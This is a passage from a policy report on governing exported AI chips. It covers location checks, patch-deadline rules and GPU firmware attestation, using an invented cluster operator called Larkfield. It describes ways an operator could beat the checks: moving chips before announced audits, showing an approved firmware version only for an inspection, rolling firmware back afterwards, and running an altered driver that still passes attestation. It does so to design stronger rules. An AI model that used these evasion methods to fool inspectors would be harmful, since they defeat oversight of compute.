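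Several conditions protect American supply. For example, exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that US customers have received. Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must certify that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized people from using them remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, and describe the buyer's physical security. In its summary of the rule, BIS says only that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", and its list of conditions does not mention firmware or security updates.

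These 2026 security terms for Chinese buyers are much vaguer than the 2025 terms for data centers in friendlier countries, perhaps because the two rules had different purposes. The 2025 terms were partly meant to prevent theft of American AI models stored abroad, while the 2026 rule is mainly about who gets the chips and whether American customers face shortages.

The H200 rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The test can catch a seller who ships a faster chip than the license allows, but it cannot show which firmware the chips will be running a year later.

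A draft rule from early 2026 came closer to a software requirement. It reportedly set tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 chips, which would have put Larkfield between the two. Buyers of small numbers of chips could have been exempt if they installed software that prevents the chips from being linked together. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft before it took effect.

Software that limited how many chips could work together would have stopped Larkfield from running its chips as one cluster after splitting itself on paper into eleven small subsidiaries. The rule would have had to specify the limit, since the eight chips in an ordinary server are already linked.

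To work for long, the condition would also have needed a version requirement, rollback protection and ongoing evidence that the restriction was active, and an exporter's promise at the time of sale provides none of these.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require safeguards that keep working after export, to detect smuggling rather than to improve patching. The most detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered in June as an addition to the annual defense bill. Negotiators may have changed the wording since.

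The amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. It defines this as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" and gives the Commerce Department four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the department considers reliable
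- location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server
- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

The "attestations" in the amendment's second option are a company's own statements, not signed reports from a device. To give one, an American company would have to keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia could do this, but a chipmaker could not after selling its chips to Larkfield.

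Only the third option necessarily involves software. If the department chose it, Larkfield would have to keep a particular program or firmware feature working on every covered chip. The amendment does not specify which version is required, or how soon an operator would have to install a fix. The department could address both in its regulations. It could also choose audits, which need no software on the chip.

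Earlier versions left the Commerce Department less choice. The original Senate bill in the U.S. Congress had the same broad definition without the list of options. An August 2025 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification", so an audit alone would not have been enough. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June version replaced those words with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the department would make to Congress, so the department could keep the requirement minimal through its own recommendations.

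The deadlines in the June version would run from the day the bill became law:

| Step | Deadline | Date if enacted on January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the planned safeguards | 210 days | July 30, 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 28, 2027 |
| Final rule and first required safeguards | One year | January 1, 2028 |
| First review of possible improvements | Two years | January 1, 2029 |
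| Any improved safeguards from that review | Two years after the review | January 1, 2031 |

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, considers this far too slow given the speed of AI progress, but notes that the department could act before the deadlines. Rehman also objects to "periodic" in the first option, because an operator that knows when auditors are coming can move chips in or out before they arrive. Inspections therefore need to be random or at very short notice. The June text does not require this, though the department could write it into its regulations.

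Chips inside the United States would be exempt, so an American Larkfield would have no duties under the act. The main requirement would also not cover chips that had reached a foreign operator before the rule took effect, unless someone later moved them to another country or transferred them. However, the department could check the location and ownership of chips already exported and keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry of exported chips.

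Two other provisions would limit the burden on industry. The amendment would not direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or features such as a kill switch, which many foreign buyers fear, though it does not clearly forbid such requirements. The department could also waive any requirement that harmed American competitiveness, but only after showing that its other export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips and giving Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

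### The defense bill

The Chip Security Act had not become law as of December 9, 2026. The Business Times reported that day that the act was in the House's final version of the defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), along with two other export-control measures. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block for at least 18 months sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The other, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

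The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The bill as a whole was therefore likely to pass, but individual measures are less certain. In 2025 NVIDIA, with the White House's support, led a successful effort to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill. This time Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the one lawmaker whose approval was still missing, agreed to all three measures in early December.

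The defense bill would also make the Commerce Department create a license requirement for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Export rules have mostly applied to physical chips, so a Chinese company could rent computing power from a cluster in another country without importing anything. If the new requirement covered that company, Larkfield might need a license before renting to it. The government could revoke that license after the rental began.

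### What a location check can prove

A location check uses a chip's response time to calculate its maximum distance from a server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The greatest possible distance between them is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light (about 300 kilometers per millisecond). If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

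A slow answer, however, does not prove that a chip is far away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely follow a straight line, and networks add delays. An answer after 20 milliseconds could come from a chip in southern China, up to 3,000 kilometers away, or from a chip that is in Malaysia as declared but has a congested connection. A regulator therefore needs servers fairly close to the data centers it wants to check, and a procedure for chips that fail the check. The June amendment would let the department require reports of such failures, after allowing a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

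Larkfield could also have good reasons to keep some machines off the internet. Those machines could not respond to a remote server, so on-site audits would suit them better. A smuggler could use a stolen key to fake a chip's location. The key's security depends on the chip's hardware and firmware, so even a rule about location may eventually need a rule about firmware versions.

A successful check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or whether its software is up to date. A chip in a Singapore data center would pass even if a banned company were renting it over the internet, which is why the remote-access measure is a separate part of the defense bill.

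### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

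Neither side is neutral, since the association represents companies that would have to build the safeguards and might lose sales, and Foster wants his bill to pass. Their statements also conflict less than they seem to. NVIDIA's engineers could know how to make a chip respond to a signal even though nobody has tried it on hundreds of thousands of chips in data centers around the world. NVIDIA's optional monitoring service suggests that collecting data from chips is practical, but a company that volunteers for monitoring has no reason to fake its location.

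It is also hard to call the whole June text "infeasible". Auditors can already count servers, and the amendment would require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when it became law. The objection is stronger against compulsory location checks. A large trial on chips in known places would show how often chips fail the check even when they are where they should be. If 1% of Larkfield's 10,000 chips failed each week, officials would have to investigate 100 cases a week from one operator.

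## How a software-version requirement is written

A version requirement can take four forms. It can name the one version an operator may run, set a minimum version, set a deadline for installing each security fix, or require a result and leave the method to the operator. No government yet requires any of these as a condition of permission to run an AI cluster. Rules for slot machines, cars, government computers and power grids use similar approaches, and a regulator could borrow from their wording.

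| Form of rule | What an inspector checks | How fast it goes out of date | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approved version | Whether the software is identical to the approved copy | At the next security fix | Load the approved version for the inspection, then remove it |
| Minimum version | Whether the version number is high enough | When someone finds a flaw in the minimum version | Install the new version but never restart the machine |
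| Deadline after each fix | Release dates and installation dates | Slowly, because each fix starts a new deadline | Write a plan to fix the flaw later, then keep extending it |
| Required result | Whether the protection works | Very slowly | Write policies that nobody follows |

### One approved version

Gambling regulators commonly use the strictest form, under which a slot machine may run only software that the regulator or an approved laboratory has tested. Many rely on GLI-11, a standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, which requires machines to allow an independent check of their software from outside. The inspector computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and compares it with the approved one. This check would detect an old version relabeled as a new one.

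The method works for slot machines because a game can run unchanged for years. But when a security fix comes out for a cluster's software, the approved version is the vulnerable one, and the operator must wait for the regulator's approval before installing the fix. If approval took 30 days, Larkfield would be exposed throughout that time to a flaw that the fix had revealed to attackers.

Inspectors can also be a security risk. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator, hid code in the equipment that inspectors used to test slot machines. When inspectors tested a machine, the equipment installed a cheat that made it pay out after a player inserted coins in a certain sequence.

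UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, is looser. Carmakers may assign an identification number to the software behind each area of approval, such as steering, and inspectors can read that number through the car's diagnostic port. The carmaker must change the number if an update requires a new or extended approval. The number can stay the same after a security fix that does not affect the approved features, so one approval can cover many versions. But two cars with the same number may then run different software, and one may lack a fix.

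A regulator could treat compulsory reporting software in the same way. It would approve what the program measures and sends. The developer could then fix flaws without a new approval as long as those functions stayed the same. The regulator would still need the fingerprint of each release to detect a version that an operator had altered.

### A minimum version

A rule such as "version 2.4 or later" is easy to check and lets operators install newer versions without asking permission. But a higher number does not always mean a safer version. Suppose NVIDIA fixes a flaw in version 10.8 of an older driver branch and version 12.3 of a newer one. A minimum of 10.8 would allow version 12.1, which still has the flaw, while a minimum of 12.3 would force operators off a safe older branch. The rule therefore needs a separate minimum for each branch.

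Linux publishers such as Canonical add security fixes to older versions of programs, so an inspector who knew only the original developer's version numbers would report flaws that the publisher had already fixed.

A new version may also be installed but not yet running. A server normally has to restart before it uses a new kernel, and many firmware updates also take effect only after a restart. Larkfield's records could list the new version on all 1,250 servers while they all still ran the old one. The rule should therefore refer to the version that is running.

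A minimum-version requirement works best for AI chip firmware because the chipmaker controls the releases and rollback protection can stop a chip from returning to a version below the minimum.

### A deadline after each fix

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets patch deadlines for federal civilian agencies. In 2021 it created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. Agencies generally had 14 days to fix newer flaws on the list and six months to fix older ones, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from the security company Tenable.

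A new directive replaced those deadlines in June 2026, and agencies had to start meeting the new ones by December 7. As CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains, the deadline depends on four risk factors: whether the flaw is on the list, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain total control. CISA publishes the answers for each flaw except on exposure, which the agency must determine itself. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* reproduces all 16 combinations, which reduce to five cases:

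| Risk factors | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three or all four | 3 days |
| On the list, with no more than one other factor | 14 days |
| Not on the list, but exposed and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Not on the list, and either exposed only or automatable on an unexposed machine | 60 days |
| Not on the list, not exposed and not automatable | Next major upgrade |

In three of the five combinations with a three-day deadline, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder.

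The directive does not apply to a private company like Larkfield. If it did, the 2025 flaw in AMI's management controllers would probably have had a three-day deadline, because it was on the list, it gave attackers control of the server, and attacks using it could probably be automated. Keeping the controllers off the internet would not have changed the deadline. To meet it, Larkfield would have had to deal with more than 400 servers a day.

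The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and noted that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies may disable vulnerable equipment or remove it from the internet instead of patching it.

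Power companies follow a more lenient rule. *CIP-007-6*, a mandatory power-grid standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires them to check for new security patches at least once every 35 days and decide which ones apply to their systems. They then have another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. A company could therefore take 70 days to act on a patch released just after a check.

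The plan can take much longer. NERC's guidance sets "no maximum timeframe", because changing a running system can threaten the power supply. A plan may set its end date as the next planned outage, and a senior manager at the company can approve an extension. This is the easiest way to comply on paper, though auditors do object. Alrich (2017), a blogger on these standards, described a company whose auditor rejected a plan that only explained the delay and promised to install the patch later. A second auditor told Alrich that the plan must specify how and when the company will address the flaw.

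The standard is also burdensome. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, criticizes it for making companies deal with every security patch, even if the flaw poses no risk to them. CISA's approach is better for clusters because it focuses the operator's time on the most dangerous flaws and does not let the operator set its own deadline.

NERC handles the start of the deadline well. The company names the source it monitors for patches to each product, and this source can be a supplier that must first approve the original developer's patch. Under such a rule, Larkfield's deadline for fixing a flaw in AMI's software would run from the date its server maker released the update. But a slow server maker would give Larkfield more time, so the rule also needs to require temporary protection for servers awaiting the update.

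### A required result

The same NERC standard treats malicious software differently. It requires companies to "deter, detect, or prevent malicious code" but lets them choose the method, because their equipment varies widely and the threats keep changing. The EU's NIS2 patching duty is similarly open-ended.

A cluster license could require Larkfield to keep outsiders from taking control of its management controllers. Larkfield could comply by patching the controllers or isolating them, and the license would not need rewording with each software release. Compliance would be hard to check, however. An inspector could hire testers to try to break in, but if they failed, that would not prove that a better attacker would also fail, and two inspectors could reach different conclusions about the same network.

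Requiring a result, rather than a specific version, works least well when the regulator distrusts the operator. The law can require an operator to "send truthful reports", but an inspector cannot tell from a report alone whether it is true. The regulator therefore needs to set a minimum version for the firmware that produces the reports. A required result is more useful for parts of a cluster that differ between operators, such as the network around the servers.

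### Who keeps the list

The chipmaker knows the most about its firmware and is the only company that can sign a new version. But it could declare old chips unsafe in order to sell new ones, or play down a flaw that would embarrass it. Google and Amazon design AI chips and run them in their own data centers, so a rule that relied on the chipmaker's list would let them write their own license conditions.

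A standards body is more independent but slow. NERC submitted revised security standards in July 2024, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees it, approved them in March 2026. They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). That pace is acceptable for setting rules on how companies manage patches, but far too slow for listing the patches they need this month.

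Chipmakers and server makers could publish their fixes and the reference values for each release in a common format set by a standards body. The regulator would decide which fixes were compulsory and by when, as CISA does, and could list a flaw even if the chipmaker disagreed.

A common format matters because chips from different makers have unrelated version numbers. If Larkfield added AMD chips to its NVIDIA ones, a minimum of "version 5" would be meaningless for half its fleet. The list should have an entry for each chip model and branch, but deadlines should depend on how dangerous the flaw is, regardless of who made the chip. Otherwise a maker that rarely admitted to flaws would gain an advantage, because its customers would have fewer updates to install.

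### Grace periods, exemptions and unsupported hardware

FedRAMP offers the closest precedent for a license that depends on patching. A cloud company needs FedRAMP certification to sell to many federal agencies. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) made new rules on handling flaws compulsory from December 7, 2026, to match CISA's directive. A company that is not ready can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, under a corrective action plan, and all agencies will be told. FedRAMP will then revoke the certification of any service that still does not follow the rules.

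This three-month grace period is for adopting the new system, not for installing each patch. A cluster license would need separate grace periods for adoption and for patches. New license holders might need several months to set up their records and testing, but an operator with a working system should not get months for every urgent fix.

A rule that exempts equipment that cannot comply also needs to settle who decides what qualifies. Under NERC's current standards, a power company that cannot meet certain technical requirements must apply for an exception, explain the problem and propose another form of protection. The new standards let the company decide for itself that its system cannot comply and choose an equally effective alternative. FERC approved the change in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) but objected to the loss of oversight, so it ordered NERC to write criteria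 for these exceptions, make companies report them and send FERC an annual summary.

The regulator should approve exemptions for a cluster in advance and give each one an end date. A cluster has thousands of nearly identical machines, so one exemption could cover all 10,000 of Larkfield's chips. Reporting exemptions after the fact may be enough for the power grid, which has many old devices with limited functions.

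Eventually the manufacturer stops releasing fixes. In February 2026 CISA issued a directive on unsupported "edge devices", such as firewalls and routers that connect a network to the outside world. It listed products with their version numbers and end-of-support dates, according to Briefly's *CISA Orders Removal of Unsupported Edge Devices to Reduce Federal Network Risk*. Agencies had three months to find the listed devices they used and a year to replace those already past their support date, as Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* explains.

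Larkfield could easily replace a few firewalls in a year, but replacing 10,000 AI chips would be much harder. At an assumed $25,000 each, the original chips would have cost $250 million, and a forced sale could send them to buyers outside the licensing system. A better rule would make chipmakers announce the end of support several years ahead. After support ends, it could let operators keep the chips on isolated networks without valuable models. Isolation would not help if the old firmware had a flaw that let the operator falsify reports. In that case, the regulator would need another way to check the chips, such as site visits.

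### Whether patch deadlines work

The best-known comparison is *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) by Bitsight, a company that scans the internet to rate organizations' security. It checked more than a million organizations worldwide for flaws on CISA's list. Federal civilian agencies, which were bound by CISA's deadlines, were 56% more likely than other organizations to meet them. Across all organizations, more than 60% of the flaws were still unfixed after the deadline. The median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws.

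The gap between agencies and other organizations suggests that binding deadlines help, but the two groups also differ in their budgets and the help they get from CISA. The gap between listed and unlisted flaws is even harder to interpret, because flaws under attack get more publicity and organizations might have fixed them sooner without any list. Bitsight scans from outside, so it would not detect management controllers on Larkfield's private network.

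More recent figures are discouraging. Tenable cites a Verizon report that organizations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. Most organizations have no legal duty to meet CISA's dates, so publishing a list is clearly not enough. (Verizon's and Bitsight's medians come from different data and do not show that patching sped up.)

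Penalties may matter less than expected. The 2021 directive made agencies report their progress but did not punish those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. If the directive caused the difference that Bitsight found, much of the effect came from reporting to a central authority. Power companies can face large fines, yet AssurX (2026), which sells compliance software, says CIP-007 is NERC's most violated standard year after year. This is partly because the standard imposes a duty that recurs every 35 days for every product, which gives a company many chances to miss one.

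### Patch everything, or patch what attackers use

The number of newly published software flaws more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new public entries by November 13. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these figures, the count also grew because more organizations are now allowed to issue the official numbers that identify flaws.

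Attackers use about 1.4% of the flaws, according to VulnCheck, and that share has stayed stable. A doubled total therefore means about 1,400 flaws under attack instead of 700.

Even so, the workloads differ much in size. About 2,200 software flaws became known worldwide each week in 2026. CISA's list had 75 deadlines in the 60 days before December 6, or about nine a week, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. Larkfield uses only a small part of the software these flaws affect. If 2% of the year's flaws affected its systems, it would have about 2,000 to deal with, and attackers would be using about 28 of them.

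Patching everything is somewhat more practical than those numbers suggest, because one release often fixes many flaws. Larkfield could fix dozens by installing each quarterly driver release, but it could not test and install a separate emergency update for each flaw. CISA's approach makes use of this by letting less urgent flaws wait for a scheduled upgrade. Tenable reports that in a trial at one large agency, only 1% of the flaws found on the agency's machines needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next major upgrade.

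A rule that covered only flaws on CISA's list would miss some that attackers try to exploit. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published flaws in a widely used medical records program on November 8. Attackers hit the company's decoy systems the next day and made more than 1,000 attempts over 23 days. As of December 4, none of the program's flaws was on CISA's list.

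A government that wants to steal an AI model might save an unknown flaw for a single target, so there would be no public record of an attack. If a cluster operator used a firmware flaw to falsify its own reports, others might never find out. The regulator therefore needs the power to require urgent fixes before anyone has seen an attack.

### A sample clause

The following clause is invented, but it combines parts of the existing rules. It sets deadlines for most software and a minimum version for each branch:

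> 1. The regulator shall publish a list of required fixes. Each entry shall give the product, the minimum version in each supported branch, and the reference values of the permitted versions.
> 2. The operator shall run a permitted version on every affected device within 60 days after the regulator lists the fix or the device's supplier releases it, whichever is later.
> 3. If the regulator marks an entry urgent, the operator shall, within 3 days, run a permitted version or apply the temporary protection described in the entry. Temporary protection may replace an available fix for no more than 30 days after the urgent marking or the supplier's release, whichever is later. An urgent marking shall not postpone any deadline.
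> 4. The regulator may extend a deadline by up to 30 days for specific devices if the operator applies before the deadline and explains the problem.
> 5. If a flaw could let an operator falsify evidence, temporary protection is not allowed, and the operator shall stop using each affected device until the device runs a permitted version that cannot be rolled back.

Suppose a flaw appears in the software of Larkfield's management controllers. Larkfield's own 1,000 servers come from one manufacturer, and the 250 it leases from the investment fund come from another.

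| Day | Event | Effect on Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software's developer publishes a fix, and the regulator lists it | No deadline yet, because neither server maker has an update |
| 9 | The first server maker releases its update | Larkfield's own 1,000 servers are due by day 69 |
| 20 | Attacks begin elsewhere, and the regulator marks the entry urgent | Larkfield has updated 300 servers; the other 950 need protection by day 23 |
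| 22 | Larkfield isolates the controllers on those 950 servers | 700 of its own servers are now due by day 50 |
| 34 | The second server maker releases its update | The fund's 250 servers are due by day 64 |
| 47 | Larkfield finishes its own servers, except for 12 on which the update fails | It applies for more time, and the regulator extends the deadline for those 12 to day 80 |
| 60 | An inspector visits | 1,138 servers have the fix, 100 of the fund's are due in four days, and 12 have an extension |

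Larkfield has complied, even though 112 servers still have a flaw that has been public for two months. This is acceptable because the controllers are isolated, so the inspector should test the isolation as well as the version numbers.

Other rules would have treated the same events differently. A flat deadline of 30 days after the developer's release would have put Larkfield in breach because no update existed for 250 servers. A rule allowing only one approved version would have made Larkfield wait for the regulator to approve both server makers' updates. Under NERC's standard, Larkfield could have written a plan to install the updates at its next major outage, perhaps months later.

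Larkfield could still evade the clause by running the permitted version for the inspection and then returning to the old one, or by altering the software that reports the version number. The reference values in the first paragraph help only if the inspector can trust the device's report of what it is running.

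## How a chip proves which software it has loaded

If an inspector asked Larkfield which firmware its chips were running, the answer would normally come from Larkfield's management software, and Larkfield could edit the answer. Attestation instead gives the inspector a report signed by the chip. NVIDIA already sells chips with this feature, mainly so that cloud customers can check a rented machine before sending it confidential data. No government yet requires attestation as a condition of operating a cluster.

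*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) sets out the sequence for the H100. Checking a single chip of the next generation still takes the same steps, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

### From the built-in key to the signed report

Attestation relies on pairs of very large numbers called keys. The private key in each pair produces digital signatures, and anyone who has the public key can check those signatures but cannot forge them. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100. It keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. Because each chip has its own private key, one updated chip cannot sign reports for Larkfield's other 9,999.

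The inspector also needs to know that the public key belongs to a real NVIDIA chip. NVIDIA confirms this with a certificate, a signed statement about who or what owns a key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced a chain of five certificates on the H100, leading up to a root certificate that NVIDIA signs itself. Some of the five come from the driver on the operator's server, and a tampered driver could supply a false root, so the checking software uses its own copy.

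When an H100 starts, it first runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. The chip runs a piece of firmware only if it carries a valid NVIDIA signature, a check called secure boot. Some of this firmware is stored on the chip's circuit board (NVIDIA calls it the VBIOS), and the driver supplies the rest each time it starts the chip. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset.

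Secure boot keeps out altered firmware, but old releases also have valid signatures. To show which release it has loaded, the chip measures the firmware by computing a fingerprint of each part. The H100's report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.

The chip signs the report with a second private key, the attestation key, which it recreates at each full reset. According to Gu and colleagues, it derives this key from a built-in secret and the fingerprints of certain firmware, so a different version of that firmware would produce a different key. The chip uses its burned-in key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, which links the report to the individual chip.

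Larkfield could still save a good report and send it again months later. To prevent this, the inspector's software sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip includes it in the report before signing. NVIDIA's software uses nonces of at least 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> numbers, too many for Larkfield to prepare reports in advance. The regulator should choose the number itself, because an operator that chose its own could reuse one from an old report.

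### Reference values and the result

The inspector now has a genuine, fresh list of fingerprints but needs reference values to check them against. NVIDIA creates these values when it builds each driver and VBIOS release, and keeps them in a central online store, with a signed file for each release. The file for one firmware version of an NVIDIA network adapter contains five measurements, four of which are fingerprints, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body.

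A program called a verifier then confirms that the certificates are genuine and that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them, and checks the report's signature and nonce. Next it downloads the reference values for the versions named in the report and compares them with the report's fingerprints. NVIDIA runs a verifier as an online service, which returns a signed result with an expiry time.

The table shows an invented result for one of Larkfield's chips, simplified from the 31 fields in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

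| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | H100 | The type of chip that signed the report |
| Chip identity | 7F3A…C2 | The individual chip, which a regulator could look up in a registry |
| Nonce matches | True | The chip made the report after receiving the inspector's number |
| VBIOS version | 96.00.9F.00.01 | The firmware stored on the board |
| Driver version | 550.90.07 | The driver release that supplied the rest of the firmware |
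| Secure boot | On | The chip checks signatures at start-up |
| Debugging | Disabled | Engineers' tools for examining the chip are off |
| Measurements | Success | The fingerprints match NVIDIA's reference values |
| **Overall result** | **Pass** | |

Passing the check shows that the firmware is genuine, but a chip with a two-year-old release would also pass if NVIDIA's reference values for that release were still valid. A version requirement therefore needs a second test, such as whether the VBIOS version is on the regulator's list. NVIDIA's process allows this because whoever requested the check applies their own policy to the result before accepting the chip.

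NVIDIA can also make an old version fail the check by revoking its reference values. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch to a version that is still valid when this happens. A temporary hold on a version adds a warning to the result. A regulator could ask NVIDIA to place a hold during a grace period and revoke the values when it ends. However, a chip that fails the check can keep working unless someone acts on the result.

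Some chips fail the check for harmless reasons. On certain chips of the H100's generation, NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels so that the customer does not have to return the chip. This changes the measurements, and drivers older than 550.127.05, including the one in the table, do not recognize the change as legitimate. If 1% of Larkfield's chips had such a repair, a rule that automatically suspended any chip that failed could suspend 100 sound ones. Installing a newer driver solves the problem, but a regulator should allow time to investigate a failure before imposing a penalty.

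### Rollback protection and the missing counter

The counter used for rollback protection sets the oldest firmware version that a chip will still load. Suppose version 8 has a flaw that lets an operator falsify reports, and version 9 fixes it. Three of Larkfield's chips might then be in these states:

| Chip | Version running | Counter | Can it load version 8 after a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | Yes |
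| B | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 9 | No |

A regulator that saw only version numbers would reject chip A and accept the other two. Larkfield could put chip B back on version 8 as soon as the check was over. Petrie therefore recommends that the attestation report include the counter's value as well as the version.

The counter also provides evidence about the time between checks, while the version number shows only what the chip was running when it made the report. If chip C's counter was at 9 on March 1, the chip cannot have loaded version 8 on any later day, because the counter never goes down.

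NVIDIA's published list of result fields does not include a counter. The measurements might cover the counter indirectly, since it could be made of fuses, and an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* lists the chip's fuses among the things measured. But the measurements are fingerprints, so a regulator could not read the counter's value from them. A separate field would be much more useful, and Petrie hoped chipmakers could simply add one.

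According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use its confidential-computing features with server firmware 1.8.0 or later for H100-generation chips are "not supported" in going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the hardware blocks the older firmware, which a regulator worried about cheating would need, or only that NVIDIA will not help if something goes wrong.

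For new chips, Petrie suggests that the manufacturer raise the counter in the factory. A counter made of fuses has a limited number of steps, because nobody can restore a burned fuse. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in this kind of memory. If each increase used one bit, 40 bits would last ten years at four increases a year, but less than a year at one a week. Chipmakers should therefore raise the counter only for updates that fix serious flaws.

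### What a pass does not cover

The "driver version" in the report does not show that the driver is unaltered. The person who started the NVIDIA forum thread had altered the part of the driver that runs inside the server's operating system, and the attestation check still passed. The reply explained that the chip measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's check does not examine the driver itself. Larkfield could therefore get a perfect result for a chip while running an altered driver.

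The server's main processor, or CPU, can fill part of this gap with its own signed report. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on protected machines, uses this feature of AMD and Intel CPUs. The CPU computes a fingerprint of a virtual machine's firmware, operating system kernel, initial files and other programs before the virtual machine starts. An altered driver would change the fingerprint if it was among those files.

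But the CPU's report describes only one virtual machine, and on a rented server the customer may have supplied everything in it. Larkfield's own operating system runs underneath. The technology treats that system as untrusted and encrypts the customer's data so that Larkfield cannot read it. This is enough for a customer who only wants privacy, but a regulator that has ordered Larkfield to fix the Copy Fail flaw also needs to know whether Larkfield's system has the fix. The reports from the CPU and the AI chip could both pass even if it doesn't.

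Management controllers also need separate evidence. NVIDIA makes security components that measure the firmware of a server's management controller, its CPU's start-up firmware and the switches between its AI chips. These measurements would help a regulator after a flaw like the one in AMI's software, but only on servers that have the components.

Attestation also gives little information about the customer's program, because the CPU measures what is in the virtual machine at launch and the customer can load other programs afterward. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on signed records of the code and data used to train a model. Such records would be useful to a regulator that wanted to know what a company had trained, but a rule about firmware versions does not require them.

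Even for the firmware, the result applies only to the moment of the check. IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft standard for combining Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPU reports, states this limit and requires a new check if anyone adds a GPU. Since the firmware can change only after a reset, a trustworthy record of resets would show an inspector which chips' firmware might have changed since the last check.

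Older AI chips offer weaker evidence. According to Nertney, the V100, three generations before the H100, checks its firmware at start-up, and the H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. A start-up check alone gives a remote inspector nothing to examine, so a regulator might have to exempt older chips or inspect them in person.

Confidential computing also slows some jobs. In 2023, encryption limited traffic between the CPU and an H100 to about 4 gigabytes per second, although calculations inside the chip ran at full speed. Imposing that delay on operators just to check a version number would be hard to justify. NVIDIA's attestation software now also works without confidential computing on supported chips. Larkfield's H100s may not be among them, since NVIDIA's daily monitoring service offers attestation only on newer generations.

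### Processors from other makers

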